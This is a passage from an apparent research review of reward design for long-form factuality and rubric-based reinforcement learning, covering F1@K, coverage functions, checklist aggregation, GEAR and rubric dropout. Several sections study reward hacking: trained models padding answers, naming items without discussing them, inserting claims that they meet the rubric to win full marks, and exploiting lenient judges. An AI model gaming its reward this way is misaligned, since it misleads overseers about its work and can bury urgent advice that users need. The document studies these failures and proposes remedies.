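recall = (1/|R|) Σ_{f ∈ R} 1[some subset of G covers f].

The definition refers to subsets because several claims can cover a fact together. If an answer states that a bridge opened in 1932 and closed fifty years later, it covers the fact that the bridge closed in 1982. An answer with 30 claims has over a billion subsets, so a system can't try them all.

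Judges also find omissions less reliably than errors. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) compared how two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, judged long descriptions of images. The correlation between their counts was 0.54 for false claims and 0.33 for missing facts. When Gemini could compare one model's descriptions with human-written ones, it found an average of 0.80 missing facts per description. Without the human-written ones, it found only 0.44 in the same descriptions.

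In the same study, training on a single score for the whole description sharply reduced false claims, but it also made the descriptions shorter and caused them to leave out more. This effect was strongest when the judge had no other description to compare against.

### Counting facts without naming them

F1@K, the measure that Wei and colleagues introduced with SAFE, avoids the need for a list by setting a target number of facts, K. Song and colleagues adopted it for VeriScore. If an answer y makes T claims and S of them are supported, then

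P = S/T, R_K = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2 P R_K / (P + R_K).

The score is 0 if no claim is supported. The middle formula measures recall by counting supported claims, so an answer gets full marks for recall once it has K of them, whatever they are about.

The table shows four answers to one question with K = 10, assuming that the system does not remove duplicates.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1@10 |
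|---|---|---|---|
| One true claim | 100% | 10% | 18% |
| Ten claims, eight of them true | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The same ten claims, and ten copies of a true one | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Ten true claims about a related subject | 100% | 100% | 100% |

F1@K solves the problem of the one-claim answer. But it rewards repetition more than precision alone does, because repeated claims raise recall as well as precision. It also gives full marks for ten facts about immigration law in reply to a question about Leon Wildes.

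The choice of K causes another problem. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of the models they tested, separately for each type of task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, object that a fixed K can overestimate coverage on simple questions and underestimate it on complex ones. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, point out that this K depends on the behaviour of the models being evaluated. If every model began to leave out half the claims it now makes, the median would fall and the answers would still look complete.

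Chen and colleagues considered K too arbitrary and reported the number of supported claims instead. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses the K-based measure as the main test of a new training method, with K set to the median number of supported claims.

### Lists of expected facts

The alternative is to write the list despite the difficulties. Liu and colleagues built lists for 1,096 questions in the FactRBench benchmark. For some questions, they collected facts from highly rated human answers on Reddit. For the others, they had four language models answer and pooled the facts that passed a check against search results. They excluded questions with many acceptable answers, such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, because no list could be complete. Among the twelve models they tested, those with the highest precision did not always have the highest recall.

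Jafari and colleagues build their list from documents that a search system retrieves for the question. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. The two ratings combine into an importance score, imp(f), and recall becomes

Σ_{covered f} imp(f) / Σ_{all f} imp(f).

An answer now loses more for leaving out a central fact than for leaving out a minor one. The six models tested covered the very important facts better than they covered the full list.

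Jafari and colleagues also conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall, but their results support this only in part. It held for all six models on biographies and on a varied set of writing tasks, but three had higher recall than precision on LongFact. The precision figures are also unusually low, at 14.1% for the best model on biographies. Most claims failed because the retrieved documents did not confirm them, not because the documents contradicted them, so a short reference list can make a good answer look inaccurate.

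Dejl and colleagues compared three ways of finding what an answer leaves out. The first compares individual facts from the answer with those from the source texts. The second compares responses to questions about the answer and the source texts. The third asks a language model to read everything and list what is missing. This last method was surprisingly effective and needed the least computation, but it was less robust and gave less detailed results.

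### Training with a list

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes how a team at Baidu used such lists to calculate rewards. For each question, the team had the original model write eight answers, checked the claims in them against Wikipedia, and kept the supported ones after removing duplicates and unimportant items. Each item is then consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The recall reward is the share of all items that are consistent, and the precision reward is the same share with missing items left out.

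If a list has 20 items and an answer gets 12 right, contradicts 2 and leaves out 6, its recall reward is 12/20 and its precision reward is 12/14. Repeating an item does not increase either reward. Because an answer can also contain false claims that are not on the list, the team added a truthfulness reward, which is the average score that a separate model gives to the answer's claims.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. Recall and precision are for LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. The win rate compares each trained model's answers with the original model's on LongFact questions.

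| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
| List only | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| List and truthfulness | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |

With the Baidu reward, precision rose by 29 points but recall fell by almost half, which is clear evidence that rewarding truth alone can lead to omission. Chen and colleagues' precision-only model did not lose content in this way. Unlike their reward, the Baidu reward has no "+ 1" in the denominator, and all its versions penalize excessive length. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

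The evidence that the list itself is necessary is weaker. In another comparison, starting from a different model, the team rewarded FActScore together with the number of claims. Recall on LongWiki was 61.6% and precision was 56.8%, compared with 66.3% and 59.7% for the full method. Counting claims therefore achieved much of the improvement. Recall in these tests was also measured by counting supported claims, against a target of 32, so it does not show whether the models included the right facts.

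A list made this way also can't contain anything the original model never wrote. If none of its eight answers about drain cleaner warned against mixing products, the warning would not be on the list, and the trained model would lose no reward by omitting it.

### Rewarding each fact only once

Research on summarisation dealt with repetition long before language models wrote long answers. Lin and Bilmes (2011), in *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization*, studied how to choose sentences from a set of documents to make a short summary. They wanted a measure of quality with diminishing returns, so that a sentence adds less when the summary already contains more. Formally, if A and B are sets of sentences, A is contained in B, and v is a sentence outside B, then the measure V must satisfy

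V(A + v) − V(A) ≥ V(B + v) − V(B).

A plain sum of sentence scores meets this condition only as an equality, because each sentence always adds the same amount. A coverage function does better. It gives each fact i a value c_i and adds up the values of the facts that the text contains:

V(A) = Σ_{i ∈ Γ(A)} c_i,

where Γ(A) is the set of facts in A. Repeating a sentence leaves Γ(A) unchanged, so it adds exactly nothing.

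Suppose each of the three instructions in the drain cleaner answer is worth 1 and the warning about toxic gas is worth 3. The table compares this coverage function with the sum and mean of the original sentence scores.

| Version of the answer | Sum | Mean | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 | 0.875 | 6 |
| Flushing repeated three more times | 6.2 | 0.886 | 6 |
| Warning dropped | 2.7 | 0.9 | 3 |
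| Contradictory instruction added | 4.4 | 0.88 | 6 |
| Flushing moved to the front | 3.5 | 0.875 | 6 |

Coverage does not reward the repetition, and dropping the warning halves the score. Coverage does not detect the contradiction or the wrong order. Adding a sentence never lowers the score, even if the sentence is false, so a designer still needs a separate penalty for errors.

Lin and Bilmes also proposed a softer version that does not need a list of facts. It groups sentences by topic, adds up the values within each topic, takes the square root of each total and adds the results. Suppose a summary contains one sentence worth 4, which gives a score of √4 = 2. Adding a sentence worth 9 on the same topic raises the score to √13, or about 3.6. Adding a sentence worth only 4 on a new topic raises it to 2 + 2 = 4, so the sentence on the new topic is the better choice.

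This version discourages repetition but doesn't stop it. If a model rewords the first sentence and the system counts it again, the total rises from 2 to √8, or about 2.8. The detail term that Chen and colleagues used, λ log(1 + F), has the same weakness. Each further supported claim adds less to the reward, but the term doesn't distinguish between topics, so a tenth fact about immigration law adds as much as a first fact about Leon Wildes would in its place.

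Lin and Bilmes selected from existing sentences, whereas a language model can reword the same fact each time. A coverage function withholds reward for a repeated fact only if the system recognises the fact when it is reworded. The program that Cheng and colleagues used to detect repeated text failed because it did not recognise reworded facts.

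## Whether the addition or the criteria are at fault in checklist rewards

A rubric avoids some of these problems because the designer lists the expected content before the model answers. Repeating a fact can't earn credit for the same criterion twice, and an answer about a related subject should meet very few criteria. Yet models trained on rubrics still learn to write long, padded answers that can miss or bury the main point. Some researchers blame the judges and the criteria, while others blame adding up the verdicts. Rubrics offer the most direct test of these explanations because a designer can replace the judge, rewrite the criteria or change how the verdicts are combined.

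### The weighted sum and its main alternative

For an answer y to a prompt x, Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward as

r(x, y) = Σ_j w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ_j w_j,

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale. It does not affect how answers to the same prompt rank, because every total is divided by the same number.

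Suppose a medical rubric has two Essential criteria, two Important ones and two Optional ones, weighted 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 each, for a total of 4.0. One of the Essential criteria is telling the patient to seek emergency care. An answer that omits this but meets every other criterion scores 3.0/4.0 = 0.75. An answer that meets both Essential criteria and one Important one scores 2.7/4.0 = 0.675. Training would favour the first answer, though it is more dangerous.

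Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. They compared it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the answer alongside the whole checklist and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then decide that a missed emergency outweighs everything else. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, and Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle".

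The same experiments show that the criteria matter too. Models trained with whole-checklist scoring scored 35.9% on HealthBench when a language model wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and 32.0% when it wrote them without reference answers.

### When the judge gives credit too easily

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of failure. The judge can credit criteria that an answer does not meet, or the rubric can leave out something important. To study the first kind, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies checked the judges' verdicts but was not used in training.

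On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of verdicts in both subjects. The weak judge, which Gunjal and colleagues used for training, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, the team listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They defined the exploitation rate as

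(weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the credit the model gained from one check to the next was unearned. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On HealthBench, the model with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one with the strong judge kept improving.

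The team sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types:

- **Partly met (36.0%):** the criterion asks for several things and the answer provides only some of them.
- **Never stated (34.6%):** the judge infers something that the answer does not contain.
- **Loosely matched (29.4%):** the answer covers a related idea or the general topic instead of the specific point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. A better judge therefore makes the same kinds of mistake less often.

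Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found a more blatant example. They trained a model to imitate answers written by a stronger model that could see the rubric, then continued with reinforcement learning on the rubric score. After 600 steps, 75.2% of its answers to science questions contained phrases about their own quality or compliance. One answer described a derivation without giving it, included a claim that it met the rubric, and received full marks. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for such claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The criteria and the method of adding up the scores had not changed, so the fault was in the judging.

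To remedy this, they changed the first stage so that the stronger model guided the student word by word through the student's own answers. After the same reinforcement learning, only 1.7% of answers contained such phrases, and regrading barely changed the score. The loopholes a model learns to exploit during reinforcement learning therefore also depend on the habits it starts with.

### When the judge is right and the answer is still worse

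Using a strong judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three judges compare a model's answers from before and after medical training that used the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the model from before this training on 78.4% when it did not.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers became more complete by 1.07 points, but less concise by 2.91, less relevant by 1.10 and less accurate by 0.85. The stronger judge still helped, since overall quality fell by 0.95 points with it and by 2.26 with the weaker one.

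Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the criteria are at fault. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to those that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% went to those that require an answer to be correct or to avoid something. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Listing every way an answer could be bloated, overconfident or subtly false is much harder than listing what it should mention.

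This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. All these runs combined the verdicts with a weighted sum, so the damage could come from the missing penalties, the addition, or both. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and trained each configuration only once.

### Keeping the criteria and changing the rule

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) starts from the same reversal but attributes it to the addition. The team trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics, and measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage, the usual measure of success, is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient. Physicians agreed on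 these criteria, which were kept out of training. A language model scored both measures and agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another.

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became four times as long. The trained model replied to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

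The team then changed one part of the training at a time. Each figure for a trained model is an average over three runs.

| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria scored separately and summed | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, whole checklist scored at once | 36.7 | 34.9 |
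| Sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |

The lower limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the loss. The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests, yet appropriateness stayed just as low. Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and scoring the whole checklist at once recovered nearly two fifths.

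The training data do not seem to be the cause. RubricHub also supplies example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, and a model only trained to imitate them scored 66.3 on appropriateness. The visible harm therefore came from optimising a model against a rubric, not from using one to choose good answers.

### What the model gains from each criterion

The team explains these results by how much the expected reward rises when the model becomes more likely to meet a criterion. Under a sum, the rate for criterion i is its share of the total weight, however hard it is to meet. If criteria count only as a group, and the model meets each one independently with probability p, the rate for criterion i in group k is

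(W_k / Σ_l W_l) × Π_{j ≠ i} p_j,

where W_k is the group's weight and the product runs over the other criteria in the group.

Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria. When their scores are summed, the expected reward rises with the chance of meeting each criterion at a rate of 1/20 = 0.05. Suppose four of them are instead grouped, with their scores multiplied together and the group given a weight of 4/20 = 0.2. The model meets three easy criteria 90% of the time but makes the right decision about urgent care only 20% of the time. The rate for the urgent care criterion becomes 0.2 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.146, while the rate for each easy one drops to 0.2 × 0.9² × 0.2 ≈ 0.032, so the model now gains most by improving its decisions about urgent care.

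Grouping can also remove almost all of the incentive. If the model meets each of the four criteria only 20% of the time, the rate for each is 0.2 × 0.2³ = 0.0016, so improving any one of them adds almost no reward.

Before any training, the team tested the reward's incentives by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. The table includes ProRubric, the team's full method, which rewrites each group of criteria as a short description.

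| Edit to the answer | Sum | Groups, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed each reward by about one point, so the smallest differences mean little. The first row shows the clearest result. Adding up the criteria rewards a mention with no discussion, and grouping the same criteria removes that reward.

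The last row supports the theory less well. If the main fault of addition is that it lets a model make up for missing the key decision, deleting that decision should lower the score sharply under grouping, but it barely lowered the score under either rule. One possible reason is that the untrained model's answers already failed many of the groups, and a failed group has no credit left to lose.

### What grouping leaves unexplained

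ProRubric sorts a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding what to do next. Each group's description ends with a failure clause, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. With these clauses, appropriateness reached 36.8 and coverage 35.0. Removing most of the clauses lowered appropriateness to 34.5.

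A failure clause is in effect a new criterion about what to avoid, the kind Mahmoud and colleagues say rubrics lack. ProRubric therefore draws on both explanations. In this experiment the clauses contributed less than the grouping, and their effect of 2.3 points is smaller than the variation between training runs.

Even ProRubric's appropriateness remained 17 points below the untrained model's. The lower score is partly a trade-off, because its answers covered far more of the detailed criteria, but they also averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Judging without a rubric, one judge preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in about two thirds of the pairs it decided, while another preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

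Adding scores across groups probably doesn't explain most of the remaining gap, although the team attributes the gap to it because the reward still sums the groups' scores. In the team's own results, a version with only one group, where there is nothing to add, reached 36.9, and scoring the whole checklist at once reached 36.7. Neither did meaningfully better than ProRubric.

The fault may lie with the judge. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the untrained model's answers when the stricter evaluation judge did not. After training on the sum, the share rose to nearly half. The model had apparently learned to write answers that this family of judges accepts, much as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

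The grouping experiment also changed more than the rule for combining scores. The judge read a group of criteria, with an instruction that all of them must hold, and returned one verdict, rather than scoring each criterion for a program to combine. This may have changed its verdicts even though the wording of the criteria stayed the same. The improvement could therefore come partly from asking the judge a better question.

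### Why medicine suffered more than writing

With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The team links these differences to what the criteria ask for. Many medical criteria can be met by mentioning something, while a science criterion might require the model to derive a threshold energy, not just name it. In science, 195 of 300 edits that only named an item left the reward unchanged.

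Science answers got worse anyway, because the sum also rewarded correct material that nobody had asked for. Adding such material raised the reward by 10.8 points in science and 22.7 in medicine. Changing the rule helped less in science. Grouping the original criteria, scoring the checklist as a whole, or rewriting each criterion while keeping the sum recovered at most 3.2 points. ProRubric, which groups and rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5. In science, changing both the rule and the wording therefore worked better than changing only one.

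It is uncertain whether the science answers became worse overall. When judging without a rubric, one judge almost always preferred the trained model's answers, while the other preferred the untrained model's in 90% of the pairs it decided. On writing tasks, both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained model's answers, even though extra material raised the reward there too. The team suggests that a model may work new material into a story instead of appending it, but leaves the question open.

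### Discounting credit that depends on something else

Grouping treats all the criteria in a group alike, but in many rubrics one criterion makes sense only if another is met. For example, advice on what to do until the ambulance arrives is of little use if the answer never tells the patient to call one. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* that weighted sums wrongly give the dependent criterion full credit in such cases, even when the judge is right about each criterion.

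Their method, GEAR, has a language model mark these dependencies before training. If the judge gives criterion i a score of p_i, GEAR replaces it with

q_i = p_i × Π_j [q_j + (1 − q_j) λ_ji],

where j runs over the criteria on which i depends. The factor λ_ji is the share of credit that remains if criterion j fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if criterion i does not apply at all without j. The reward is then the usual weighted sum, with q_i in place of p_i.

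Suppose calling an ambulance is a strong prerequisite for the advice on waiting. The judge scores the instruction to call at 0.1 and the advice at 0.9. The adjusted score for the advice is

0.9 × [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2] = 0.252.

A flat sum would score the advice at 0.9, and a hard gate would score it at 0. If the judge had scored the instruction to call at 0.9, the advice would have scored 0.828.

Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule, using the same judge and criteria. The scores are averages over three sets of tasks, in medicine, writing and law.

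| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

This isolates the rule's effect better than the grouping experiment does, because the judge scored every criterion separately under all three rules. Having the right dependencies also mattered. On the medical tasks, a version with randomly rearranged dependencies scored 55.8, compared with 56.7 for the flat sum and 62.9 for GEAR.

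Another of their tests supports the opposing view. They wrote each dependency into the criterion itself, so that the judge would credit the advice on waiting only if the answer also told the patient to call an ambulance. With an ordinary sum, these rewritten criteria scored 70.2 averaged over both models, compared with 66.5 for the original criteria under the same sum and 73.3 for GEAR. Better wording alone therefore achieved more than half of GEAR's improvement.

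GEAR's results also have a weakness that the physicians' criteria were meant to expose. The main scores come from rubrics much like the training rubrics, so they are closer to a measure of coverage than of appropriateness. In blind comparisons, people preferred GEAR's answers to the flat sum's in 72.9% of decided pairs. This is encouraging, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the medical advice was sound.

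### Why conjunction helped and gating hurt

Strictness alone cannot explain why grouping helped in one study and hard gating did worse than a flat sum in the other. The conjunctive rule used in grouping is in principle stricter than a gate, which removes credit only for the criteria that depend on the failed one.

A more likely explanation is how each rule uses the judge. Hard gating applied a fixed rule to separate scores from a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, so one mistaken score could remove credit the answer deserved. In 300 cases with human labels, hard gating kept 23% of the credit dependent criteria deserved, while GEAR kept 65%. In the grouping study, the judge read all the criteria in a group and gave one verdict, so errors on individual criteria did not accumulate in the same way.

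If a judge recognises each satisfied criterion 90% of the time, with independent errors, a program that requires five separate passes will reject 41% of the answers that meet all five. Real judges can do worse. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited answers so that each violated exactly one criterion. Two judges that checked each criterion separately flagged the violated one and no others in only 27% and 34% of cases.

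Asking for one verdict per group carries the opposite risk. The most common error Mahmoud and colleagues found was passing a criterion that the answer only partly met, and a group of criteria is one long criterion with many parts. The judge may therefore have passed some groups despite an unmet criterion, which the conjunctive rule forbids. That leniency could have helped training by leaving some reward for the model to learn from.

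In both studies, making the credit for one criterion depend on the others helped. The results with partial credit also suggest that the benefit does not come from strictness. When the judge in the grouping study could rate each ProRubric group on four levels instead of pass or fail, appropriateness was 36.3, almost the same as with the strict version.

A hard gate may still work when the verdicts are reliable. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* applies its gate to questions about images. Each question has only about three criteria, and a program checks roughly 60% of the criteria. Training the judge raised the share of rubrics it scored entirely correctly from 51.9% to 87.3%. Models trained with this reward averaged 77.7 to 78.2 over 15 tests, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for models rewarded on the final answer alone. But the two rewards differ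 in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much the gate contributed.

### Why the rule can matter less in evaluation

Qian and colleagues' October 2026 study concludes that the rule for combining verdicts matters much less than the criteria, which seems at first to contradict the case against adding verdicts up. They kept the criteria and each judge's verdicts fixed, combined the verdicts in four ways, and measured how often the higher-scoring of two answers was the better one. Accuracy ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge and from 71.3% to 73.3% with the other.

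However, all four rules were weighted averages. They differed in how they set the weights and whether they first averaged within branches of the rubric, but none required several criteria to be met together. The result agrees with the finding in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that new weights did not help, and does not conflict with the finding that grouping did.

As with step scores, the choice of scoring rule can also matter more in training than in a test on finished answers. A good answer usually meets more criteria of every kind, so most reasonable rules rank it above a poor one. Suppose two rules disagree on only one pair of answers in a hundred, because one of the answers mentions many items but misses the diagnosis. Choosing the worse rule lowers test accuracy by at most one percentage point. But training with that rule rewards the model for writing more such answers, and they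 may soon become common.

### Remedies that keep the sum

Other proposals from 2026 still add up the scores for individual criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly remove 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only some of the time. They trained with a weaker judge and checked the results with a stronger one.

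When Qwen3-8B was trained without dropout, its score from the stronger judge on difficult medical questions peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. Late in training, the stronger judge's score averaged 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with half of the criteria removed. On science questions, it averaged 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with it. Peak scores were similar, so dropout mainly slowed the decline. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers led to a score of 27.0% on the medical questions, which was worse than using neither method.

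Similar criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. A variant that removes similar criteria as a block raises this to 50% and improved the results further.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* addresses a different problem with the sum. Judges often give continuous scores, and some criteria produce a wider range than others. If meeting one criterion typically raises its score by 30 points and meeting another raises its score by 10, the first has three times the influence even with equal weights. The paper proposes limiting how far any one criterion can separate two answers. This ranked answers more accurately than the other methods tested, but a model can still make up for failing one criterion by meeting others.

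Developers can also stop training before the damage grows. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a repeat of the training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, so developers would have to stop very early. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no panel of judges. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. When this gap stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score was highest.

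### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies varies the rule, the judge and the criteria independently in the same experiment. A decisive test would train copies of one model with every combination of these choices:

- **Rule:** a weighted sum, groups that must hold together, or GEAR's discount.
- **Judge:** a weak model or a strong one.
- **Criteria:** the original rubric, or the same rubric with added criteria that penalise false, irrelevant and badly placed material.

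In all 12 combinations, the judge would have to score every criterion separately and a program would then apply the rule, so that changing the rule wouldn't also change what the judge is asked. Three training runs for each combination would make 36 runs, which is feasible with the small models in these studies. Clinicians who had not seen the rubrics would then compare the trained models' answers with the untrained model's.

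If addition is the main fault, changing the rule for combining scores should restore appropriateness even with the original criteria. If missing penalties are the main fault, the added criteria should restore it even if the scores are still summed. If lenient judging is the main fault, switching to the strong judge should produce most of the improvement on its own.

The existing results suggest that the addition rule, the criteria and the judge all contribute. Changing the rule recovered at most two fifths of the loss in medicine, rewriting the criteria achieved over half of GEAR's improvement, and a stronger judge more than halved the drop in quality that Mahmoud and colleagues measured in medicine. Only the full experiment would show whether these gains add up or whether the remedies fix the same errors. A stricter rule might help only when the judge is accurate enough to apply it.
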